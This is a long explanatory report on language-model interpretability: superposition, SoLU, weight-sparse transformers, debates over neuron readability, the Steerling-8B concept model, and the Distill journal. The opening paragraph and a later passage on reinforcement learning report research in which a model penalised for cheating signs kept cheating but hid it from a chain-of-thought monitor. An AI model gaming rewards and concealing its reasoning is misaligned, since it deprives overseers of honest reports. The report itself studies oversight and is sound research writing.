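Developers cannot preserve this benefit simply by rewarding models for reasoning that looks honest. Baker and colleagues tried penalising their model whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. OpenAI is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without this side effect, and for monitors that read activations instead of text. It says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries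 over to new situations. It also monitors all of Astra's tool use, inside and outside the company, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

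## Experiments on whether a readable network must be weaker

If less of a model's reasoning appears in its written output, people who want to understand the model will increasingly have to study its internal computation. Several groups have tried to make this easier by training networks with a simpler structure, and measured how much performance they gave up. These experiments are among the most direct tests of the trade-off claim for language models. Their results differ widely, partly because each group defined "interpretable" differently.

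### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

A transformer has *MLP layers* between its attention layers, which process each token separately and contain thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to produce its activation. A network would be easiest to understand if every neuron stood for a single thing. Some neurons come close, such as those in image-recognition networks that respond to curves or to dogs' heads. Many others, which researchers call *polysemantic*, respond to things with no obvious connection. The best-known example, from an image network, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

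The usual explanation has been *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A feature is any property of the input that helps the network do its task. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and three features matter: cats, cars and teapots. If each neuron handles one feature, the network has to ignore the third. But it can fit in all three by giving each its own pattern of activations, which amounts to three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

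| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Teapot | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the results. For a picture of a cat, the activations are 1 and 0, so "cat" scores 1 while "car" and "teapot" each score −0.5. If the later layer treats negative scores as zero, its answer is exactly right. When a cat and a car appear together, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and both features score 0.5 instead of 1. This error is called interference. If each feature appears independently in one picture in a hundred, only about 1 per cent of the pictures with any of them contain more than one, so adding the third feature rarely causes this error. But a researcher who studies neuron 1 will find that it reacts to cats, cars and teapots.

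Superposition would explain why a readable network might perform worse, since a network limited to one neuron per feature would have to drop some features. In the example, though, adding a third neuron would let the network represent all three features without overlap. The hypothesis therefore implies that a readable network has to be larger, and so more expensive, but not that it has to perform worse.

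### Softmax Linear Units

At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to train models with less superposition, and described the results in *Softmax Linear Units*. They changed the function that an MLP layer applies to its neurons. The usual function treats each neuron separately, but theirs, called SoLU, depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of numbers in the layer, and softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Each number is multiplied by its weight, so large numbers suppress small ones, and (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that uses a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favour features that have a neuron to themselves.

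Neurons seemed much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a step called LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, and this removed the loss. The new models, which ranged from 10 million to 50 billion weights, performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. They did better at arithmetic and worse on a test of general knowledge, but showed no consistent difference across benchmarks. Training slowed by less than 1 per cent.

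To measure interpretability, members of the team looked at about 20 passages on which a neuron had fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. After a minute or two, they marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, they marked about 60 per cent of neurons as interpretable in the modified version and about 35 per cent in the ordinary one. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the figures were 42 and 33 per cent. They tested 60 neurons from each model, so this last gap is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

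SoLU helped most in the early layers, where the team had made almost no progress with ordinary models. They found, for example, separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

LayerNorm, however, might have been reintroducing superposition. When a feature is spread across many neurons, SoLU can shrink the whole layer's activations, but LayerNorm then scales them back up. The feature can therefore still affect the output while looking negligible to anyone who reads the activations before LayerNorm. One researcher checked this by sorting about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely to be on unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but the effect was striking. Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU could mislead researchers into thinking they understood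 all of a model's features.

They later became more pessimistic about their measure as well. A neuron's strongest firings reveal little about what it does when it fires weakly, especially in a model designed to make the strong firings look clean. Some of the interpretability gained without a loss in performance may therefore have been only apparent.

The two versions fit the superposition hypothesis, because performance fell when the design discouraged overlap and recovered when overlap could return. Elhage and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence. They had originally added LayerNorm to improve training, so part of the recovery may have been unrelated to overlap. They needed to remove the performance penalty because a company would otherwise have to spend millions of dollars more to train an interpretable model only as good as its present one. They thought it would be hard to persuade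 companies to do this, even if the gain in interpretability were dramatic.

### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers gave up much more to get much simpler networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while holding most of their weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. A neuron with so few connections is unlikely to take part in many unrelated computations.

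The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One was to close a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. For each task, a search procedure looked for the smallest part of the model, called a *circuit*, that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. The procedure froze all other components at their average activations, so they carried no information about the particular input. Gao and colleagues considered a model more interpretable if its circuits needed fewer connections.

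Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, or *dense*, models with a similar loss on Python code. The circuits were sufficient for their tasks. They were also necessary, because performance on a task collapsed when the researchers removed its circuit and kept everything else.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. The first is positive for either kind of opening mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

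The most convincing result came from a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an error that researchers had not yet seen is stronger evidence for an explanation than fitting known examples, which many explanations of a neuron can do.

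Gao and colleagues also measured the trade-off directly. When they kept the total number of weights fixed, zeros included, and set more of them to zero, the circuits shrank but the loss rose. When they made the model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the circuits shrank and the loss fell. This agrees with the example of the cats, cars and teapots, in which an extra neuron made sharing unnecessary. The frontier, meaning the best available combinations of low loss and small circuits, therefore improves as models grow. Training on more text did not improve it in the same way, because it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

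A wider model takes more computing power to train, however, even if most of its weights are zero. Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Better training methods could reduce this gap, for instance by preventing the problem of many neurons that never fire. But AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered among them, and Gao and colleagues think these sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

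The researchers also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they accept that larger models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. One workaround is to train a sparse model to imitate a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, changing how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark changed which mark the dense model predicted. Developers might then use the dense model and study the sparse one, perhaps only for important behaviours such as deception.

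A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, which makes the overall share look very high. If 999 of every 1,000 weights were zero, that share would be 99.9 per cent even if nobody understood any of the others, so the result for the nonzero weights is the one that matters.

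### Were ordinary networks readable all along?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been solving the wrong problem. He had helped establish the case for superposition by studying InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which almost no neuron in the last layer seemed interpretable. He now thinks that ordinary flaws in the network's design made that layer messy, and that weak tools made it look worse.

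Engineers have since changed how they build such networks to help the deep layers learn. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with these improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If he is right, engineers working on performance made networks easier to understand by accident, the opposite of what one would expect from the trade-off claim.

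He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, each neuron in the smallest versions should have responded to the largest number of unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. This tests superposition better than a collection of readable neurons would, because the two explanations predict different results.

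Cammarata also rejects the original evidence. In the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, a car feature appeared to spread into several dog neurons. This would be storage only if a later layer recovered the car feature from the combination, as happens in the three-feature example. He says that nothing in the network does this, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to Newsroom America (2026), which summarised reporting by MIT Technology Review, he found that the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both.

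He thinks most neurons that seem to detect a mixture of unrelated things have developed in steps. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last stages would find no connection.

The evidence from language models is less direct than the InceptionV1 experiment because it comes from inspecting finished models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons had one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7 per cent of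 neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

That comparison is not a good measure of how much models have changed, because the results evidently depend heavily on the test. At about the same time as the OpenAI project, Elhage and colleagues found a third of the neurons in ordinary language models interpretable after a minute or two of reading. Cammarata says his own figure also depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

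### What counts as one job

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. The V shape shows why this is a problem. With enough ingenuity, people can find something in common between almost any two things, so a description that fits the known examples proves little unless it also predicts new ones.

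Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents studied each neuron and wrote a description, and another model used only the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. That is a fairly easy test, since a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell apart from random text than from a passage about Utah. In a harder test, the judge had to estimate how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. Substituting these estimates for a switched-off neuron repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues still conclude that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

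A neuron can also fire for unrelated concepts yet have a simple effect on a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes "John" a more likely answer. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. The work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, so this support for the essay's general view does not come only from the company that published the essay.

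*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that circuits built from ordinary neurons could be as sparse as those built from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to untangle a model's activations. Together, these results make a good case that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

### From readable neurons to an understood model

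Newsroom America also reports an objection from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks people understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. His estimate does not contradict the figure of 90 per cent, because the two describe different things. Someone could know what every neuron responds to and still be unable to say how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Elhage and colleagues made the same point in 2022, writing that labels for all the millions of neurons in a model like GPT-3 would not by themselves give people a picture of the whole.

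The combinations also get larger as models grow. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in most of their model's MLP neurons raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, whereas the circuit for closing a quotation has nine connections.

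The model that Tigges and colleagues chose may also make their results look better than they are. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons. They left one group that is always in use untouched, and when inneratom-ai included it in the count, the share of neurons kept rose from about 8 to about 18 per cent. In two other models of this type, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted similar tokens together, but this may not be true of the model that Goodfire used.

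testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that such findings depend on the text used to test them. One of the original reasons for studying the insides of models was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on 95 per cent of ordinary passages could fail on exactly the rare inputs that matter for safety.

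Superposition may also exist outside the neurons. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which later layers read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that this shared list needs compression much more than the MLP layers do, and that superposition in both places would cause too much interference. If she is right, the essay could be correct about neurons, and models could still rely on overlapping features to pass information between layers.

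Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata has agreed that some readers took his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons that people can read to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

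### A law or an engineering cost?

The experiments set very different standards, and the strictest one has so far been met only in small models.

| Evidence | What counts as interpretable | Scale | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | One rule explains most of a neuron's strongest firings | Up to 50 billion weights | About none |
| SoLU without LayerNorm | The same, judged informally | Preliminary models | Like losing 30–50% of the model's size |
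| Weight-sparse transformers | A small circuit does a whole task | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute |
| Retrained InceptionV1 | A neuron is easy to interpret | Image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes | None expected, since the changes were meant to help learning |
| Qwen3-32B audit | A neuron has one main job | 32 billion weights | None, since nobody altered the model |

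None of this shows that every way of making a network more readable must weaken it, and there are already apparent exceptions. One is the retrained InceptionV1. Another comes from *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a component that lets language models process images, with and without a constraint that made its output match concepts already labelled in the language model. The constraint slightly hurt a model with two billion weights, improved the results of Llama-3.1-8B on most benchmarks, and had a mixed effect on a model with nine billion weights. This is a mild constraint on a small part of the system, so the result is weak evidence about making a whole model readable, but it shows that such a constraint does not always lower performance.

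There is good evidence that models currently perform worse when researchers insist on circuits simple enough to follow from beginning to end. At equal training compute, the comparison the trade-off claim requires, weight-sparse models perform much worse than dense ones. Some of this gap comes from chips designed for dense networks and from immature training methods, but nobody has established how much would remain with ideal chips and methods. The superposition hypothesis predicts that some would, because a network without overlapping features needs more neurons, but the evidence for superposition is weaker than it seemed in 2022.

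Making single neurons readable may reduce performance very little or not at all, and better designs may even have made them easier to read. The most useful next experiment would repeat the InceptionV1 comparison with language models. It would train old and new designs on the same text at several sizes, and people who doubt the essay would decide what counts as one job for a neuron. inneratom-ai has announced a smaller test, a labelling study of the claim that 90 per cent of neurons have one main job.

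## Steerling-8B: a language model trained to use named concepts

Developers can decide in advance what some of a network's internal numbers should mean and train it to use them that way, instead of searching the finished network for neurons that people can interpret. Guide Labs, a start-up, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights and a built-in vocabulary of more than 33,000 named concepts. The company also trained much smaller models with and without a concept vocabulary and compared them at equal training compute, which directly tests the claimed trade-off between interpretability and performance.

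### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues introduced the *concept bottleneck model* in 2020. It makes a prediction in two steps. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, give the example of a model that grades disease in a knee from an X-ray. The first step estimates features that doctors look for, such as the joint space and bony growths on the femur, and the second computes the grade from those estimates alone. The training data has labels for both, and training minimises

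loss = error in the grade + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts count. A doctor who sees that the model has misjudged the joint space can correct that number and get a new grade.

These models have a known weakness called *leakage*. If the list of concepts leaves out something that helps predict the grade, training tends to pack it into the concept estimates, so the number labelled "joint space" carries other information too. Sinha and Zhang also describe a study in which researchers covered the part of an image that showed a concept, and the models still reported a value for it. Remedies for leakage include adding unnamed concepts or a channel that bypasses the concepts. Loosening the bottleneck can also recover lost accuracy, but the named concepts then account for less of the prediction.

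### How Steerling splits up a prediction

Steerling uses both remedies. A transformer turns the text into a list of numbers, h, for each position. In an ordinary model h goes straight to the output layer, which gives every possible token a score. Steerling has a *concept module* in between, which rewrites h as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

Here k comes from the named concepts, u comes from about 101,000 unnamed concepts that formed during training, and ε is whatever remains. Each concept has its own list of numbers and an activation between 0 and 1. To get k, the module multiplies each named concept's list by its activation and adds up the results. The output layer also only multiplies and adds, so the score of a token y splits in the same way:

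score of y = k·W + u·W + ε·W

where W is the output layer's list of weights for y, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Suppose the text so far is "After the meeting, the bank raised its", and the candidates for the next word are "rates" and "fees". Two named concepts are active, "monetary policy" at 0.9 and "consumer complaints" at 0.5. At full activation, "monetary policy" would add 4 to the score of "rates" and 1 to the score of "fees", while "consumer complaints" would add 0 to "rates" and 3 to "fees".

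| Source of the score | "rates" | "fees" |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary policy (0.9) | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Consumer complaints (0.5) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Remainder | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 4.3 | 3.5 |

Between these two tokens, a lead of 0.8 gives "rates" a probability of 69 per cent. If a user sets "monetary policy" to zero and holds the other rows fixed, the scores become 0.7 and 2.6, and the probability of "rates" drops to 13 per cent. The user can work this out from the table without running the model again.

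Unlike most language models, Steerling is a *diffusion* model, which learns to fill in tokens that the training program has masked. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, filling the positions within a block in any order. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because the mask comes to mean "no information here" during training. They can then measure how much each word of a prompt mattered by comparing it with a mask, a baseline that models trained only to predict the next token don't have.

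### Where the concepts came from

Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to label text because a trillion tokens were too many to label by hand. The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had Mistral-Small, a language model with 24 billion weights, tag each passage. For a passage about a fishing trip in the Pokémon cartoon, the tags covered its subject ("anime"), purpose ("storytelling"), tone ("lighthearted") and details ("fishing-techniques").

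This produced about 14 million different tags, which the team grouped by meaning into 80,000 clusters. Mistral-Small scored the clusters for coherence, the team discarded about 17,000 of them, and Mistral-Small named the rest. Several rounds of merging near-duplicates left a vocabulary of 33,732 labels. Almost all describe content, while about 80 describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups, and only eight concern alignment. The team then trained a smaller model on these examples to label any passage, and ran it over the whole training corpus of 11 billion passages.

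Nine annotators checked a small sample of concepts, seeing only the words most typical of each. In 55 per cent of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable idea, and in 17 per cent that the words were incoherent. In a blind test on 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different names fitted the words. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names that other people had written. Language models are evidently good at naming such clusters, though the test covered only a tenth of one per cent of the library.

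A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. During training, the program therefore combines a concept's activations at the masked tokens t:

activation for the passage = 1 − Π (1 − activation at t)

Three tokens with a value of 0.5 each give the passage a value of 0.875. The training loss includes the mismatch between this value and the label. Other terms in the loss train the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named concepts leave out, without duplicating the named ones.

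### The comparison at equal compute

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary next-token predictors and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For every family they set four compute budgets, and for every budget they trained four to six sizes of model, giving the smaller ones more text so that each used about the same compute. A curve through the results shows the lowest loss that the budget could buy. They then fitted

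lowest loss = a × C^α

where C is compute. The more negative α is, the faster the loss falls.

| Family | α | Fall in loss from ten times the compute | Estimated loss with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 13% | 1.86 |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 15% | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11% | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15% | 1.94 |

If anything, the penalty shrank rather than grew, because the models with concepts improved faster. In a summary on the company's website, Madsen and colleagues say that the two kinds of model have "the same slope and a small constant gap", but the 90 per cent intervals around the exponents do not overlap in either pair. The paper attributes the steeper slope to the smallest models. Every model with concepts has the same concept library, which makes up about 89 per cent of the weights when the rest of the network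 has 10 million weights, but only 4 per cent of Steerling's. The smallest models with concepts therefore do unusually badly, which makes the improvement at larger sizes look fast.

The size of the gap is harder to determine. Madsen and colleagues call it a small, fixed offset, but they express it as a change in the exponents rather than a difference in loss at a given compute budget, and with different exponents the gap can't stay fixed. For the next-token models, the ratio between the two losses falls by about 2 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute. The estimates in the last column of the table are too uncertain to show that models with concepts would eventually be better, though taken literally they imply it.

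The experiment also covered a narrower range of compute than the paper states. Its budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50 rather than three orders of magnitude, and the budgets for models with and without concepts overlap over only about a factor of ten. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, almost 250 times the largest of these budgets. The team predicted from the small models that Steerling's loss would be 2.61, and it was 2.72. That is a good forecast for such a large extrapolation, but Guide Labs trained no version of Steerling without concepts, so nobody knows how much the concepts raised the loss at that size. The forecast's error of 0.11 could easily be larger than that increase.

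The models with concepts had an advantage that the budgets do not reflect. Their labels contain information that came originally from Mistral-Small, a far larger model, and this information may have helped the models predict text. Running the labelling model over Steerling's corpus also took compute, but by a rough calculation only about 2 per cent as much as training.

Even with these reservations, this is good evidence that a model can include a concept module of this kind with little loss of efficiency. Weight-sparse transformers, by contrast, needed at least a hundred times the compute of ordinary ones, though they make whole circuits readable.

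### The comparison with other developers' models

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling with six open models of about the same size on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Training compute (Steerling = 1) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
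| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

The six average 57.8, so Steerling is about six points behind with less compute. This gap is weak evidence of how much interpretability reduces performance, because the models also differ in their training text and in many of their developers' choices. Training text alone can make a large difference. When the team trained Steerling on another 10 billion tokens from a mixture heavy in mathematics, its score on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K rose from 14.0 to 44.1 per cent, with the concept module still in place. Steerling's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek is also due to GSM8K, since both have higher averages on the other six benchmarks.

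LLaDA is the closest match because it is also a diffusion model, and it scores ten points higher than Steerling. The gap might come from the concept module, the difference in compute, or the data. After training to follow instructions, Steerling fell further behind, averaging 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, against 54.7 for LLaDA. Only the equal-compute runs keep the text and the rest of the network the same, so they are much better evidence of how the concept module affects performance, though their models are small.

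### How much the named concepts explain

The exact sum covers only the last step of the computation. Before it, 32 transformer layers compute h, and those layers are no easier to interpret than any other model's. In the example, a user learns that "monetary policy" added 3.6 to the score of "rates", but not how the network computed an activation of 0.9. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

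Most of the concepts are topics, and a topic often doesn't determine the answer. After "7 × 8 =", a concept for multiplication would probably raise the scores of 54 and 56 alike, so something else must make the model score 56 higher.

Nor does exactness show that the concepts matter. The module defines ε as whatever k and u leave out, so the three parts would add up to h even if somebody filled the concept lists with random numbers. What counts is the size of each part. The paper measures this as *concept contribution*:

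contribution = (|k·W| + |u·W|) / (|k·W| + |u·W| + |ε·W|)

In the base version of Steerling, concepts contribute 87.6 per cent of the score, so about an eighth bypasses them. But this figure includes the unnamed concepts, which are trained to absorb whatever the named ones miss. In the example, "rates" gets 3.6 from named concepts, 0.5 from unnamed ones and 0.2 from the remainder, so the concept contribution is 95 per cent. If named concepts gave 0.5 and unnamed ones 3.6, it would still be 95 per cent, but the explanation would be nearly useless to a reader. The share from named concepts alone would be more useful.

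The team trained models of about 1.5 billion weights without the bypass, ε, from the start. Concept contribution rose to 100 per cent by definition, but the loss was clearly higher throughout training, and the score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25 per cent, fell from about 36 to 31 per cent. They kept the bypass, but the release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing ε from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results could be right, because the bypass may matter more during training than afterwards.

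Similarly, in Anthropic's experiments with SoLU, a strict design hurt performance and a looser one didn't. The small performance loss in the scaling experiment is for a model that can bypass its named concepts in two ways. None of the paper's tests restricts a model to its named concepts, which would probably hurt performance more.

### Who chose the measures

Concept contribution is one of four measures behind the claim that these models become easier to understand as they grow. The others are how well the activations match Atlas's labels, how little the named and unnamed concepts overlap, and how well the tokens that a concept makes more likely fit its name. All four improved with compute in both families that had the module. Increasing model size mainly improved the match with labels and reduced overlap, while adding training text mainly improved the fit between tokens and concept names.

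The people who built the model also designed the four measures, and the training directly rewards three of them. The fourth was judged by Mistral-Small, which also tagged the passages and named the concepts. If it makes an error about a subject when naming a concept, it may well repeat the error when judging. None of the measures tests whether people can predict what Steerling will do after seeing its explanations.

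The improvement was also uneven within Steerling's own training. The overlap measure, for which lower is better, rose sharply in the last third of the main run and ended at 1.91. A further stage of training brought it down to 1.55, and instruction training raised it to 2.86.

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the result. Chowdhry (2025), in *Guide Labs*, reports that the company raised $9 million to build interpretable language models, and Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, present a product that runs on Steerling. But the paper describes failures in unusual detail, and the company has released the base model's weights, so outsiders can check many of its claims.

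### Changing the output through the concepts

If the concepts drive the output, strengthening one should change what the model writes. When the team tried this on a late version from the main run, about a third of the concepts they sampled never became active, no matter how much the team strengthened them. The team then trained the model to respond to such changes, which raised its score from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how strongly the concept appears with how good the text is. Simply putting the concept's name and description in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version.

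A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* suggests that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable when the concepts have no effect on its decisions. This is wrong for the last step, where changing an activation while holding the rest fixed changes the scores. The concern makes more sense if it is about leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Such a concept would affect the output, but under a misleading name. To limit leakage, the training program often replaced the model's own activations with Atlas's labels, but phased this out in the last stage of base training because no labels are available when people use the model.

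Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Steerling from outside the company. They gave it 400 patient cases, and it flagged 51 of the 144 that doctors had judged hazardous. On the cases that a doctor had written for the study, they then tried to correct its mistakes by changing the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. One of the better settings corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Changing random concepts instead corrected 26 and lost 29, which is not a significant difference. In Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model, a steering vector taken from the model's activations corrected 19 of its 79 missed hazards and lost only 4 of its 65 correct detections.

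The test put Steerling at a disadvantage in some ways. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* points out that Steerling-8B was a base model without instruction training, so it was poorly suited to a triage prompt. Basu and colleagues describe the concept library as medical, but only about 8 per cent of its concepts fall under medicine. They also overwrote the concept activations directly, whereas Guide Labs' own tests add a concept's direction in earlier layers. Still, a hospital that bought an interpretable model so that it could correct the model's errors would want those corrections to work better than random changes.

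### From eight billion weights to the largest models

Part of the case for larger models is that the concept module would take up a smaller share of them. The module grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest of the network grows roughly with the square of the width times the number of layers. With the same library, the module would make up less than 1 per cent of the largest models.

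But a larger model has presumably also learned about more things, so a library of 33,000 concepts would cover less of what it has learned. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts, which would bring back some of the overhead and make labelling harder. If the library stayed the same size, the unnamed concepts would probably have to account for more of each prediction, and concept contribution would not show this.

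Today's leading models are also trained with reinforcement learning, whereas Guide Labs stopped at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers. Reinforcement learning could push information into Steerling's unnamed concepts or change what the named ones carry. Madsen and colleagues suggest using it to reward a model for relying on the right concepts, but this could backfire, as a similar approach did when Baker and colleagues penalised signs of cheating in written reasoning.

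## Why much interpretability research appears outside journals and conferences

Some of the best-known research on what happens inside language models has never appeared in a journal or at a conference. Elhage and colleagues published their SoLU experiments on a website run by Anthropic, and several critics of Cammarata's essay answered it in online posts. Mosbach and colleagues left work of this kind out of their count. One reason researchers published elsewhere is that journals gave them little credit for explaining things well. Another is that many came from outside academia, and some feared that their findings would help companies build stronger models.

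### Distill's attempt to make explanation count

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) argued that researchers keep adding results without explaining them well, so every newcomer has to work harder to catch up. They thought many people wanted to write better explanations but could not build a career on it because other researchers didn't see it as a real contribution. That year, Olah, Carter and others launched Distill, a machine learning journal meant to change this.

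Distill sent articles out for peer review but published them as web pages with interactive diagrams. Some came with code that readers could run in a browser. In an editorial after about a year, Distill (2018) reported that it had published 12 papers, attracted more than a million readers and averaged 23 citations per paper. That average would have put it in the top 2 per cent of academic journals, though the editors called the comparison somewhat unfair to journals that publish more.

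In 2020 the journal Distill tried a looser format, the "thread", which combined invited short articles on the neurons and circuits of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, with comments from experts in neighbouring fields and an open chat channel. One article covered a single family of neurons that detect curves, which would have been an odd topic for an ordinary machine learning paper.

The journal Distill stopped taking submissions in July 2021. Its editors no longer believed that a journal could win much credit for unusual work, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and conservative ones were unmoved even when a journal had published them (Distill, 2021). They also thought that the work involved, rather than the lack of a journal, held authors back. A Distill article often took more than 100 hours and needed someone who was good at both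 science and design.

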